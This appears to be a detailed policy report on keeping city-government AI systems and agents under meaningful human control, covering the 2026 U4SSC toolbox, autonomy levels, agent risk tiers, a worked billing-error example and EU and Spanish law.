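There is little direct evidence that hurried officials oversee AI poorly, although this is widely believed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase reliance on software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. An interface that lets officials accept a recommendation with one click but requires a form to reject it could therefore weaken oversight, even if the rules stay the same.

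If the engineer with 400 streets to approve by five o'clock gets the list at one, she has 36 seconds per street. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study typically spent 37 seconds on a multiple-choice question with a chatbot's suggestion, and they often failed to notice when the suggestion was wrong. The engineer would need to compare photographs, traffic and past repairs in about the same time.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* describes how review in a welfare office can become less thorough even though officials keep their formal powers. Heavy workloads, shortened case summaries and the timing of the software's advice all reduce the attention each case gets. The explanation is convincing, but the test used four language models as reviewers, which is weak evidence of how tired people behave.

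A city needs to know how many minutes a given kind of decision takes to review properly. The experiments with caseworkers and with recruiters and bankers did not vary the time allowed, so they cannot provide this number.

### Whether they can say no

Formal authority to overrule an AI system is the easiest condition for a city to meet, but the evidence suggests that it achieves little alone. American judges could overrule risk scores, and often did so in ways that caused harm. Hotline staff in Allegheny needed approval for some overrides, yet still declined to follow many wrong scores. The results may differ because the two groups knew and wanted different things, which a rule about authority does not change.

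Officials may also find it hard to use the formal authority they have. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their last complaint matters in practice because officials who never learn what happened after an override have no way to get better at overriding.

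Caseworkers can clear an applicant whom the software has wrongly flagged, but they have no authority to change the threshold, retrain the model or end the contract. In Amsterdam, the alderman stopped the pilot. Green's proposal has the advantage of directing questions to people at that level.

### Gaps in the evidence

None of these experiments tested real officials making real decisions with errors the researchers already knew about. The Dutch civil servants assessed teachers in a survey, the European professionals chose people to add up numbers, and Colorado's adjudicators worked on old claims that no longer affected anyone. Researchers have a good ethical reason not to plant errors in live welfare cases, since doing so would harm claimants. But without such experiments, cities have to guess how far the results apply to their own staff.

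Little is known about how well officials oversee AI over long periods. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline. That is longer than most experiments but short for a system that a city may keep for years. Better software could make oversight harder because errors would be rarer. If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and an official reviews 50 cases a day, she will encounter an error about once every 20 working days. Staying alert for weeks between errors is a different task from finding a dozen planted errors in an hour.

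Researchers are only starting to test how managers affect officials' oversight of AI. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an online experiment planned for 21 May to 22 June 2026. It tests whether management style and the way an organisation presents AI change frontline officials' decisions. Participants respond to written scenarios, so the experiment can measure how they expect to behave under a particular kind of manager, but not whether they would overrule the software when actually working for one.

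## November 2026: what the toolbox asks cities to do

U4SSC had to advise cities before researchers knew how well officials oversee AI in their daily work. The release that Gibson carried reduces its advice to four rules:

1. Start from the city's problem and not from the technology.
2. Keep public decisions under meaningful human control.
3. Strengthen the safeguards as the possible harm grows.
4. Accept that deciding against AI can be the responsible choice.

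This account of the 2026 report rests on that release, U4SSC's summary and press reports, not on the report's full text.

### Starting from the problem

Under the first rule, a city identifies a problem before it considers an AI product, so that it can compare AI with other ways of solving that problem. This reverses the order followed by an official who sees a product at a trade fair and then looks for a use for it.

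Amsterdam, for example, wanted fewer pointless investigations of welfare applicants. If many of the errors Smart Check was meant to detect were honest mistakes, a clearer application form might have prevented some of them for much less than €500,000. A city that starts by asking for a fraud model is unlikely to consider improving the form.

The answer also depends on who describes the problem. A benefits office might say too few of its investigations find anything, which suggests the city needs better screening. Applicants might say investigations delay money they need for food, and the city could avoid this by paying them while it investigates. In the release, UN-Habitat's Anacláudia Rossbach calls for residents and civil society to "meaningfully participate in shaping urban decisions". Residents and civil society groups would have the most influence at this stage, before the city has chosen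 a product.

The rule is weak because a city can easily satisfy it on paper. An official who has already decided to buy a chatbot could then write "Residents cannot get answers at night" as the urban problem. Requiring the department to estimate the cost of at least one option without AI would make this harder.

### Keeping public decisions under human control

The second rule follows from the idea of accountability, since it makes little sense to hold an official responsible for a decision she could not have changed. The rule is also stricter than U4SSC's 2024 principle on human autonomy, which allowed a system to act alone if people had agreed beforehand.

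What the toolbox asks of cities depends largely on the word "meaningful", which some governments have left vague. MoveTheNeedle.news explains the word in terms of understanding, time and authority, but does not attribute this explanation to the 2026 report. Neither the release nor U4SSC's summary includes a test of control that a city could fail.

Such a test can be simple. Before introducing software that recommends decisions on benefits, a city could ask officers to review 200 old applications at their normal speed, including 20 for which it knows the software's recommendation is wrong. If the officers caught only 5 of those errors, they would not have meaningful control, whatever authority their job descriptions gave them. Nobody would lose money, because the cases are old.

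The second rule also covers only "public decisions". New York's MyCity chatbot wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, but the landlords made the decisions. Under a literal reading, the rule would not have applied, so a city has to rely on other safeguards for chatbots that only give information.

### Which uses need stronger safeguards

The practical case for the third rule is that thorough assessments take a lot of staff time. Suppose a city has 40 AI systems and enough staff to assess five a year. Assessing them all would take eight years, and by then the city would have replaced many of them. If only six could seriously harm someone, the city could assess those in just over a year.

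The toolbox gives cities more help than U4SSC's 2024 principles, which left them to work out which systems could do serious harm. MoveTheNeedle.news describes a "traffic light" approach, with lighter safeguards for routine tasks such as drafting and transcription. Uses that affect legal rights, public safety or essential services, such as allocating housing, managing welfare benefits and operating critical infrastructure, get much closer scrutiny.

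For these uses, U4SSC recommends three additional protections:

- A human rights impact assessment examines whose rights a system could infringe, and how. For a housing tool, it might ask whether the software disadvantages disabled applicants and whether people can appeal.
- An independent review brings in someone who has no stake in the project. The supplier wants to sell the system and the department wants to use it, so neither is well placed to find its faults.
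- Consultation with affected groups can reveal problems that officials would not think of. A tenants' group might know, for instance, that many applicants share an address with relatives, which software could mistake for a sign of fraud.

MoveTheNeedle.news calls the consultation "mandatory", though it is part of a recommendation. A city that follows the advice has to consult people but does not necessarily have to do what they want, as Amsterdam's Participation Council learned.

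The grades can be hard to apply because drafting and transcription are tasks, while housing and welfare are areas of government, and one system can involve both. Software that transcribes welfare interviews might turn "I can't work nights" into "I can work nights", and an officer might rely on the transcript weeks later. In Colorado, software that only drafted questions influenced which facts a file contained. Cities should therefore grade a system by what could happen if its output is wrong, which is also the more natural reading of the third rule.

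The article gives no example of a use that belongs under the traffic light's middle colour. Road repair might be one, because nobody has a legal right to have a particular street resurfaced first, but a deep pothole can injure a cyclist. A department that wants the software has a reason to choose the lighter grade, so another part of the city should confirm its choice.

### Deciding against AI

Without the fourth rule, an assessment can easily become a list of conditions for going ahead. Officials find a risk, add a safeguard and continue, much as Amsterdam dropped a few variables when the council had objected to the whole system. The rule allows officials to report that a project should not go ahead, and they don't have to present this as a failure.

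The Hague, for example, has refused to use AI to classify job applicants. Michael Stam, a policy adviser to the city, told Cities Today that the city's AI strategy helps ensure that it acts "correctly, ethically and according to the right policy guidelines". A written strategy lets an official who turns down a popular product point to a policy instead of appearing timid.

Refusing AI can also harm people. If benefits staff take nine weeks to answer an application and software could safely reduce that to five, refusing the software leaves applicants without money for four more weeks. The release rightly says only that a decision against AI "can be" responsible. The city still has to compare the system with its existing service, including the mistakes its staff make.

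### The eight-step cycle

The new cycle, unlike the four steps U4SSC published in 2024, is about carrying out projects, so officials can apply it to a chatbot they are thinking of buying.

U4SSC says the cycle has eight steps but does not list them in its summary. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, a city first defines the public problem, identifies who could benefit or be harmed, and assigns responsibility throughout the project. The cycle links those choices to design, deployment, measurement and adaptation. This outline does not show where each step begins and ends, who carries it out, or what document they must produce.

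The release adds five questions for a city to answer during a project, covering the problem, who could benefit or be harmed, monitoring, accountability, and when to change course or stop. The last question matters because it makes stopping part of the plan, whereas New York's chatbot stayed in testing with no end date.

Ideally, a city could stop a project at several points, since stopping becomes harder as spending grows. A city that drops an idea after defining the problem has held only a few meetings. After the impact assessment, it has also used some staff time and perhaps paid a consultant. Once the system is running, the city may have moved staff to other jobs and closed the old service.

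### A library chatbot and a rent assistance tool

Imagine a city that is considering two AI systems. One is a chatbot that tells people when the library is open. The other reads applications for help with rent and recommends whether to approve them. MoveTheNeedle.news makes a similar comparison to show that two systems can need completely different oversight even if the technology behind them is much the same. The city might answer the release's five questions as follows:

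| Question | Library chatbot | Rent assistance tool |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | People arrive when the library is closed | Applicants wait nine weeks for a decision |
| Who could benefit or be harmed? | Visitors save a trip or waste one | Applicants get help sooner, or wrongly lose it and fall behind on rent |
| Who is accountable? | The head of the library service | The officer who decides each case, and the head of benefits for the use of the software |
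| How will the city monitor it? | Staff check its answers whenever the hours change | A second officer decides a sample of cases again |
| When should the city stop? | If the chatbot is less reliable than the library's web page | If officers make more wrong decisions than they did without it |

The library could stop at the first question. If people arrive at the wrong time because the web page is out of date, correcting the page would be cheaper than buying a chatbot, which might repeat the same wrong hours. If the library does buy one, a few dozen test questions, including some about public holidays, would probably be enough, and the chatbot needs no human rights impact assessment.

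For rent assistance, the city should first find out what takes up the nine weeks. If applications sit for six of those weeks because documents are missing, software that speeds up the final decision cannot shorten that delay, but a clearer form or a text message to the applicant might.

If officers really are too slow at assessing complete applications, the tool could help. It belongs in the strictest grade, so the city carries out the impact assessment, pays for an independent review and consults tenants. The city also has to work out how much time human control requires. Suppose 300 applications arrive each week and an officer needs 20 minutes to judge one properly. That is 100 hours of work a week, which would occupy about three officers working 35 hours each. If the city bought the software to manage with one officer, she would have seven minutes per application. The city could then hire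 more officers or drop the project, but it could not honestly claim that she had meaningful control.

A city that checks only a few decisions may not be able to tell whether they have become worse. Suppose that before the city introduced the tool, 8% of officers' refusals were mistakes. Afterwards, a second officer re-examines 50 refused applications without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision, and finds 6 mistakes. That is 12%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. If the city checked 500 refusals and found 60 mistakes, the plausible range would narrow to about 9% to 15%, which would be good evidence that decisions had become worse.

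Before the launch, the city should choose the sample size and the limit at which it would stop using the tool, because officials who have spent a year on a project will usually find a reason to give it a few more months. Switching the tool off would not help people the city had already refused, so the plan should also include reopening their cases.

The library chatbot could later move into the stricter grade if, for example, the city adds answers about who qualifies for rent assistance. The software would barely change, but a wrong answer could persuade someone not to apply, and the city would then have no refusal to review. Officials should treat the addition as a new project and start the cycle again.

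### Contact points and complaints

MoveTheNeedle.news reports that U4SSC recommends human points of contact, along with non-digital or assisted channels for essential services. For example, a city might offer paper forms or a counter at city hall, or have a clerk help residents fill in the online form.

These channels most obviously help people who have no internet connection or find websites difficult, but they also help everyone else when the software is wrong. A café owner who doubts a chatbot's advice about refusing cash can phone someone who knows the law. A city can also switch AI off more easily, because the counter is still open and staff still know how to do the work. But running two channels costs more than running one, which may remove much of the saving that justified the software.

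U4SSC also wants complaints to reach someone with the authority to act. The contact in Helsinki's parking entry may not have that authority. Even an officer who can reverse a wrongful refusal may be unable to change the software that recommended it. If 30 people complain about the same mistake and 30 officers each correct one case, the software will keep making the mistake. Somebody has to compare the complaints and report repeated mistakes to an official who can change or stop the system.

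Even a good complaints procedure misses people who do not know that software was involved, such as a waiter whose employer follows a chatbot's advice to keep his tips. Complaints can therefore supplement regular testing but not replace it.

### Templates and measurement tools

In its summary, U4SSC does not describe what the report's measurement tools measure or what officials have to fill in on its templates. Templates could help a small city with no AI specialist, since a space for the accountable official's name makes it easier to notice when nobody has been named. But they can also encourage people to write whatever will complete the form. Officials can answer "Is there human oversight?" with a simple yes, so it would be more useful to ask how many minutes an officer has for each case, which others can check.

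Two of the publications released with the toolbox also deal with measurement. One is a guide for assessing whether a city's digital transformation has improved people's lives. It covers the city's capabilities, how people use its services and what results they get, and a companion document defines 100 indicators. For the library chatbot, a city might ask whether it works in the languages residents speak, how many people use it, and whether fewer people arrive when the library is closed. The last of these matters most, and the number of conversations is a poor measure of it.

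U4SSC describes the other, on "AI-driven" performance indicators, as a report on using AI and unusual sources of data to measure how a city is doing. Readers could easily mistake it for a way of measuring AI. It might help a city learn about its streets faster, but that is different from finding out whether an engineer can overrule the software that ranks those streets.

### Who answers for the system, and what suppliers owe

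The toolbox improves on the 2024 principles by tying responsibility to individual projects, so a city now has to consider who is accountable for the particular system that affected a resident.

However, the release puts this as a question, and a city can answer it badly. If the city names only "the digital services department", a resident cannot tell who will explain why she was refused benefits. Naming a project manager is not much better if the manager has no say over benefits. For decisions about individuals, a city needs to name one official who answers for the decision and can correct it, and a more senior one who answers for using the software and can stop it. Otherwise the officer who approved a bad recommendation may take the blame for a system that somebody else chose.

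Oversight is also difficult because cities often depend on suppliers for the information they need. A city cannot investigate a wrong refusal if the company keeps the records, and last year's tests are no longer reliable if the company has since replaced the model. Neither the release nor U4SSC's summary explains what the 2026 report requires of suppliers. U4SSC published procurement guidelines for smart cities in May 2023, covering public spending on digital projects from beginning to end. Its new guide to AI agents includes templates that cover procurement.

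A city can settle much of this in the contract. It could require access to the records behind each recommendation, notice before the supplier changes the model, and the right to have an independent reviewer test the system. It also needs an affordable way out. Suppose a city signs a five-year contract at €100,000 a year and discovers after the first year that the software is making decisions worse. If it has to pay for the full term, it still owes €400,000 after it stops using the software, and it must also pay for a replacement service. Officials could still follow the fourth rule, but it would be much easier if the contract let them leave after a failed trial.

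## 2026: AI agents and autonomous city services

AI agents make the toolbox's rule of human control harder to follow because they act without a person directing each step. The rent assistance tool recommends a decision and then waits for an officer. An agent with the same job might ask the applicant for a missing payslip, calculate the payment, enter it in the accounts and send a letter before any officer opened the file.

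Suppose a city's water department receives 200 leak reports a day, and its agent takes 12 actions on each, such as looking up the address, choosing a crew and sending a text message. Approving all 2,400 actions at one minute each would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five officials. The city bought the agent to avoid that work, so officials would set limits in advance and monitor what it does. They might let the agent book repairs that cost up to €2,000 but require it to ask before shutting off water to a hospital.

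Errors also add up over many steps. If each action is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 12 actions will be right for only 89% of leaks. About 23 of the day's 200 reports would then involve at least one mistake. An official who checked a sample of individual actions would still find 99 in 100 correct. One mistake can also cause others. Tomorrow.City's *Agentic AI drives urban systems* describes city management as countless decisions an hour, each of which can set off "a domino effect".

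Setting limits is also a human decision, and officials can make it very carefully, but the person who approves the €2,000 limit knows nothing about the leak outside a particular house.

### The guide to autonomous cities

U4SSC published the guide *Autonomous cities and AI* in July 2026, four months before the toolbox. In its summary, U4SSC describes cities "increasingly managing services with minimal human intervention". The text, written solely by U4SSC's chair, Okan Geray, is more cautious. Geray calls the autonomous city a "largely exploratory" idea and rejects the notion of a city without human governance.

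Geray defines autonomy as a system's capacity to perform selected functions "without direct human intervention", within boundaries set by law, policy, technical design and institutions. A city is autonomous to the extent that its systems are. A traffic signal that measures congestion and adjusts its own timing is autonomous to some degree, while one that changes every 60 seconds is only automated.

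The guide breaks such a system into five parts. In a water network, sensors measure pressure, and software interprets a sudden drop as a leak. A decision-making part chooses which valve to close, and a motor closes it. A learning part uses the result to improve the next response.

Geray then distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A city can assess the level separately for how a system perceives, decides and learns. The examples in the table are illustrative.

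| Level | What the person does | Example in a water network |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Reviews the system's advice, decides and starts the action | Software suggests a valve, and an engineer closes it |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches the system act within tight limits and can intervene | Software closes the valve while an engineer watches |
| Human-in-command | Sets the goals and rules but takes no part in individual actions | Software closes valves under rules that the head of the department approved |
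| Human-out-of-the-loop | Cannot monitor or override the system while it operates | Software runs the network, and nobody can stop it mid-operation |

"Human-in-command" sounds like the strictest control, but it's the second most autonomous level.

Geray is too optimistic about the first level, claiming that direct oversight "inherently" reduces the risk and that liability rests "entirely with the human operator". The caseworkers in Los Angeles had this role, yet a chatbot's wrong suggestions often misled them. Placing all liability on the operator also invites the misplaced blame Green warned about. Geray's advice elsewhere in the guide is better: assign liability clearly among public authorities, suppliers, operators, designers and oversight bodies.

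To assess a system, officials answer nine questions about its autonomy and score it on 20 general factors. These factors include the nine principles of 2024, one of which is accountability, but a system doesn't have to reach a minimum score. Officials can then average the autonomy scores across the city, giving more weight to critical systems. Suppose a city has four equally weighted systems, three at level 1 and one at level 4. The average is 1.75, which looks low even though nobody can override the fourth system while it runs. Geray warns that averages can hide serious risks and recommends publishing a risk profile beside them.

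The guide's method has four steps: measure current autonomy, set a target, act to "enhance the extent of autonomy", and evaluate the results. Geray says the highest level is not always preferable, and a city could set a low target. However, the third step is worded for cities that want to increase autonomy. A city that finds its services are already too autonomous would have to adapt the method.

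Geray asks for substantial oversight. Systems should record their actions, have a fail-safe and a clear way for people to override them, and be piloted before the city expands their use. Geray also says residents should be able to contest decisions that affect them. The override requirement is hard to reconcile with the fourth level, which by definition has no override during operation.

U4SSC's *Artificial intelligence in cities* lists nine case studies that U4SSC published to go with the guide. At least four are about transport: public transport in Shenzhen, self-driving vehicles in Dubai, mobility in Calgary and traffic lights in Beijing. The others cover Valencia, Songdo, Budapest, Guna in India and an industrial zone in Zaozhuang, China. None of the titles mentions welfare, housing or another service in which software affects what residents are entitled to. Good results with traffic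 lights would be poor evidence that a city can safely let software refuse benefit claims.

### Whether the guide fits the rule of human control

The toolbox calls for meaningful human control of public decisions, but the guide includes a level at which nobody can intervene. A defender of the guide could reply that the levels measure autonomy without recommending any particular amount. Geray tells cities to choose a level for each function and be careful where safety, rights, essential services or vulnerable people are involved. The guide also says that decision-making authority "cannot be fully delegated" to automated systems.

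This defence works well for traffic signals, where the public decision is whether buses, cars or pedestrians get priority. A council can make that decision before the software runs, and few people would call each change of a light a public decision. A city could therefore keep its signals at human-in-command and its benefit claims at human-in-the-loop, and follow both documents.

The opposite reading starts from Geray's description of the fourth level as systems that formulate "policy or operational decisions" without human intervention. Making policy is clearly a public decision. Geray attaches conditions to this level, including very rigorous testing and legislation on liability, but does not rule it out for any service. Those conditions could prevent some errors and settle who is liable for the rest, but they would not give anyone control.

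Human-in-command has the same weakness as U4SSC's 2024 principle on human autonomy. Under either, the last human decision affecting a benefit claim may come months before the applicant files it.

Cities can therefore follow both documents when using AI to run equipment, but for decisions about individuals they would need to add a rule of their own. The simplest rule would be that no system that refuses, charges or penalises a resident may go beyond the first level. This would protect people only if the official had time to judge each case. Where the documents conflict, cities have good reason to prefer the toolbox, because ITU and UN-Habitat issued it jointly, whereas the guide carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of U4SSC's members.

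### Risk tiers for city agents

U4SSC released two reports on AI agents alongside the toolbox. This account is based on U4SSC's published summaries, not the full texts. According to U4SSC, *Good practices for city AI agents* contains four risk tiers, 18 areas of good practice and templates for topics such as accountability, human oversight, procurement and cybersecurity. The summary does not name the tiers, explain what each requires or list the 18 areas.

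The toolbox sorts uses of AI with a traffic light, which presumably has three colours, so a city that adopts both publications will have to match four tiers to three colours. An agent could easily need an independent review under one scheme but not the other.

An agent's tier should also depend on the most harmful action it can take. If an agent can only draft corrected water bills, a mistake can waste an employee's time. If it can also send the bills, a mistake can cost a resident money, and if it can disconnect people who haven't paid, a mistake can leave a family without water.

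The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published separate advice for state and local agencies in August. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) gives four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. An audit trail is a record of what an agent did, when, and with what information. It matters more for agents than for the library chatbot because an agent may make a mistake in the third of 12 steps, while the resident sees only the last.

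Cressman gives separate guidance for agents that staff use and agents that deal with the public, and a review path for different types of change. The review path is particularly useful because an engineer may need only a few minutes to give a drafting agent permission to send bills.

### Connecting agents across departments

The other report, *An urban federated agentic AI framework*, covers agents that work together across departments and outside organisations. In a federated system, each department keeps its own agents and records but exchanges information with others under common rules. U4SSC says the framework contains shared rules, a layered architecture and example scenarios, and that it lets organisations coordinate services "while retaining control of their systems, data and responsibilities".

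A layered architecture divides the work of connecting systems into parts that engineers can change separately. One layer might check which agent sent a message, another might define a term like "private pipe" so that every department uses it the same way, and another might record the exchange. These examples are illustrative, since U4SSC's summary does not list the framework's layers.

Common rules could also make it easier to get rid of a bad agent. *From Asphalt to Algorithms*, from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, argues that cities need shared standards to keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one company's products. If the billing agent can communicate only with a water agent from the same supplier, a city that wants to replace one may have to replace both.

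Agents also need a reliable way to identify each other. On 9 July 2026, ITU announced a focus group on this problem. The group will examine how people and agents can authenticate one another and how agents' actions can remain accountable, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). The concern is partly that agents could take unauthorised actions across connected systems in ways that are hard to audit, as Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group* explains. Authentication would help with impostors, but it would not catch an incorrect message that really comes from the water department's agent.

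The phrase about retaining responsibilities suggests that each department is accountable for its own agent. This is a sensible starting point, because departments know their own work, such as water pipes or billing tariffs. But it leaves unclear who is accountable when an agent follows its instructions correctly but relies on a mistake from another department.

### A leak, a closed road and a wrong bill

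Suppose a resident sees water coming up through the pavement outside her house and reports it on the city's website. The water department's AI agent has to work out whether the leak is in the city's main or in the private pipe to her house. It compares her description with past reports, records "private pipe" and books a crew for Tuesday.

The roads department's agent reads the booking and closes the street from eight until four. The billing department's agent reads the same booking and adds €240 to her next bill, because in this city owners pay for repairs to private pipes.

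On Tuesday the crew finds the leak in the city's main, repairs it, and records this in its notes. The billing agent has already finished its task and does not check the record again, so the resident receives the bill six weeks later.

The billing agent applied the right rule to a wrong fact. If she phones the billing department, an employee could truthfully tell her that its software worked as intended and that she should speak to the water department. The water department could answer, also truthfully, that it never charged her anything. U4SSC's guidance settles some of this, but not all:

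| What has to happen | Who should do it | Support in U4SSC's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the charge and cancel it | A billing official with authority over charges | The toolbox wants complaints to reach someone who can act |
| Correct the record of the leak | The water department | Under the federated framework, organisations keep control of their data |
| Find other residents with the same problem | Both departments | The 2024 principles want people to be able to have wrong results corrected, but do not assign this search |
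| Stop the billing agent from charging people on the basis of unconfirmed records | Unclear | Geray wants responsibilities assigned, but does not say who should own a link between departments |

The crew needed the street closed wherever the leak was, so the roads department has nothing to correct. But an official there should still be able to explain the closure to a shopkeeper who lost a day's trade.

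Finding other wrongly billed residents could matter far more than correcting one €240 bill. If the water agent makes the same mistake in two of its 200 reports each day, 730 households a year will receive bills they do not owe, totaling €175,200. Many will pay because they cannot tell where the leak was. The city could find these households by comparing the agent's records with the crews' notes, but only if it has kept both. If the water department deletes the agent's logs after 30 days, the evidence will be gone before the resident's bill arrives.

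Requiring a billing officer to approve every charge might not have helped. The officer would have seen "private pipe, €240", an ordinary charge, and had no reason to question it. Someone monitoring thousands of actions would probably not have noticed it either.

A rule that stops the billing agent from charging anyone until the crew has confirmed the leak's location would protect the resident better than an official's approval. It would delay some bills by a few days but prevent this error entirely. This case is a good argument for letting officials supervise some agents through well-chosen rules.

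But somebody has to think of the limit. The water department may not know that another agent uses its records to charge people, and the billing department may assume that the records are reliable. Before connecting two agents, a city should name a senior official who is responsible for the connection, can switch it off, and has to ask what happens if the first agent is wrong. Without such an official, the resident may get her €240 back while the next household receives the same wrong bill.

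### Agents that cities have used

Kansas City's agents are much more modest. *How Kansas City's AI agents are transforming people management* (Andrews, 2026) describes three that help city employees with staffing questions. Hannah is a general helper, Daryl helps managers prepare supervisory documents, and Carla gives guidance on coaching employees. The city works around the clock, so a manager on a night shift may need advice when nobody from human resources is available.

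These assistants advise and help with drafts, so a manager still decides what to do. They are closer to chatbots than to the agents in the leak example, and their popularity with staff doesn't show that officials can control software that takes action itself. They still carry some risk, because a badly drafted warning could count against an employee for years and a tired manager may not read it closely.

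LaToya Black, who manages recruitment for the city, said "we kind of made it a family" so that employees could identify with the assistants. She recalled staff saying, "I asked Hannah, and she told me I need to talk to Daryl." The names probably make the software less intimidating, but they could also obscure who is accountable, since an employee who gets bad advice from Daryl needs to know which human to complain to.

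Milan is closer to the federated model. In November 2026 the telecoms operator Fastweb + Vodafone and the consulting firm BIP began working with the city's innovation board, universities and businesses to test agents there. Telecompaper's *Fastweb + Vodafone and BIP test agentic AI for urban services in Milan* reports that the partners want agents to coordinate public and private services, not just answer individual requests. It is too early to know whether this works.

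Private partners make accountability harder to arrange. In the leak example, the mayor can order both departments to correct the bill. If a private company's agent had supplied the wrong record, the city could demand the logs and a correction only if their contract allowed it, and the resident could not vote the company out.

Methods for testing agents are also unfinished. Ben Dhaou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cities*, outlined the plans of a U4SSC working group on agents, led by Geray. The group is supposed to develop ways to check that agents remain stable, transparent and safe in real conditions, but its work was still under way when the toolbox came out. Cities that connect their agents before the group finishes will have to design their own tests, which should include deliberately giving one agent a false record and tracking how far the error spreads.

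## After the launch: legal force and the 2027 pilots

U4SSC invites cities to use the toolbox, but no city has to run such tests or follow anything else in U4SSC's guidance on AI. If a program wrongly refuses a resident help with her rent, she may be able to challenge the refusal under her country's law, but she cannot sue the city for ignoring the toolbox.

U4SSC's reports often do not commit even the organisations behind them. *A framework for enabling people centred cities through digital transformation*, which U4SSC published in November 2025, has a notice that its opinions "do not necessarily represent" those of the authors' organisations or U4SSC's members. The 2024 principles and the July 2026 guide to autonomous cities have similar notices, so the toolbox probably has one too. ITU and UN-Habitat would still find it hard to disown the toolbox, because they issued it jointly and their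 leaders promoted it. In the release that Gibson carried, ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, praised it for turning "international standards and responsible AI principles" into guidance for better services.

A disclaimer makes little legal difference, since the guidance would be non-binding even without it. But an official arguing with a supplier is in a better position if she can quote the UN rather than only a group of authors.

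### How voluntary guidance can become binding

The quickest way to give the toolbox legal force is through a contract. If a city copies the toolbox's call for independent review into its purchasing terms, a supplier that signs must allow the review, and the contract can let the city withhold payment if the supplier refuses. But the supplier owes this duty to the city, and residents usually aren't parties to the contract, so they can do little if the city never asks for the review.

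ITU could also turn parts of the toolbox into a technical standard. ITU's standards are voluntary too, but a purchasing officer can require one by number, and a legislature can refer to it in a law. U4SSC's performance indicators have partly followed this route. They rest on an ITU standard, and U4SSC publishes reports on whether the data a city submits follows the required method, most recently for Bonao and San Pedro de Macorís in the Dominican Republic. *COP31 leaders call for AI, digital twins and IoT* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, leaders at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya urged governments, cities and companies to adopt shared measurements, with the indicators as a common basis. The call did not make the indicators legally binding.

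More standards may follow, since Fira de Barcelona says ITU's agreement with Smart City Expo is meant to promote international standards for "trusted" AI in cities. Some parts of the toolbox would be easier to standardise than others. Engineers could agree on what an AI agent's log has to record, but they would struggle to write a standard for how long an officer needs to judge a benefit claim.

A third possibility is national law. The best documented example comes from outside the UN. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted non-binding principles on AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's updated definition, which gives those words legal force in 27 countries. But a definition is easy for a legislature to copy. Cities would probably resist a duty to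 give officers 20 minutes for each case, because it would cost them a lot.

A ministry or development bank could refuse to pay for a city's AI project unless the city followed the toolbox. A small city that depends on grants might take that condition more seriously than a law that nobody enforces. No funder seems to have announced such a condition in the month since the launch.

### What the law requires of Málaga

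Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first cities to sign up as pilots. Málaga has the strictest AI rules of the three because it is in the EU.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for essential benefits, so a rent assistance tool would almost certainly count. A library chatbot would not count, and software that ranks roads for repair probably would not either, so the Act would give little help to the engineer with 400 streets to approve.

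Suppliers of high-risk systems must build in the means of human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the city to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. These articles cover much of what meaningful human control requires. They do not mention time, but a court or regulator could decide that an officer with seven minutes for a case that needs 20 lacks the necessary support.

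Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk systems. The city has to describe:

- how and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people it could affect, and what harm they could suffer;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

It must then notify the market surveillance authority. The toolbox calls for independent review and consultation with affected groups, neither of which Article 27 makes compulsory. It also recommends human rights impact assessments for critical infrastructure, which Article 27 exempts. The toolbox could therefore still be useful in Málaga, even though the city already has binding rules.

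The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as deciding on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A pilot that ran from April to November 2027 would end before any of these duties applied. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, so software that Málaga introduces during the pilot could remain exempt for longer.

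Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the exceptions allows a national law to authorise such decisions if it contains suitable safeguards.

A city might try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this riskier in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. A court could apply the same reasoning to a benefits office whose staff almost always follow the software. The city's records would then be important evidence of how often officers disagreed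 with it.

Spanish law is more specific about who is accountable. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 applies only when a public body acts by wholly electronic means, with no public employee directly involved. The public body must then name in advance who is responsible for specifying, maintaining and supervising the software, and which body people can appeal against. The toolbox leaves cities to work out much the same things themselves. If Málaga added an officer to approve each result, it would probably no longer have to name anyone responsible for supervising the software, even if the officer approved every result.

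A binding law can still have weak enforcement. Each EU country decides how far regulators can fine public authorities under the AI Act. Under Spain's data protection law, the regulator can declare that a city council has broken the rules and order it to correct the problem, but cannot fine it.

### Dubai and Baghdad

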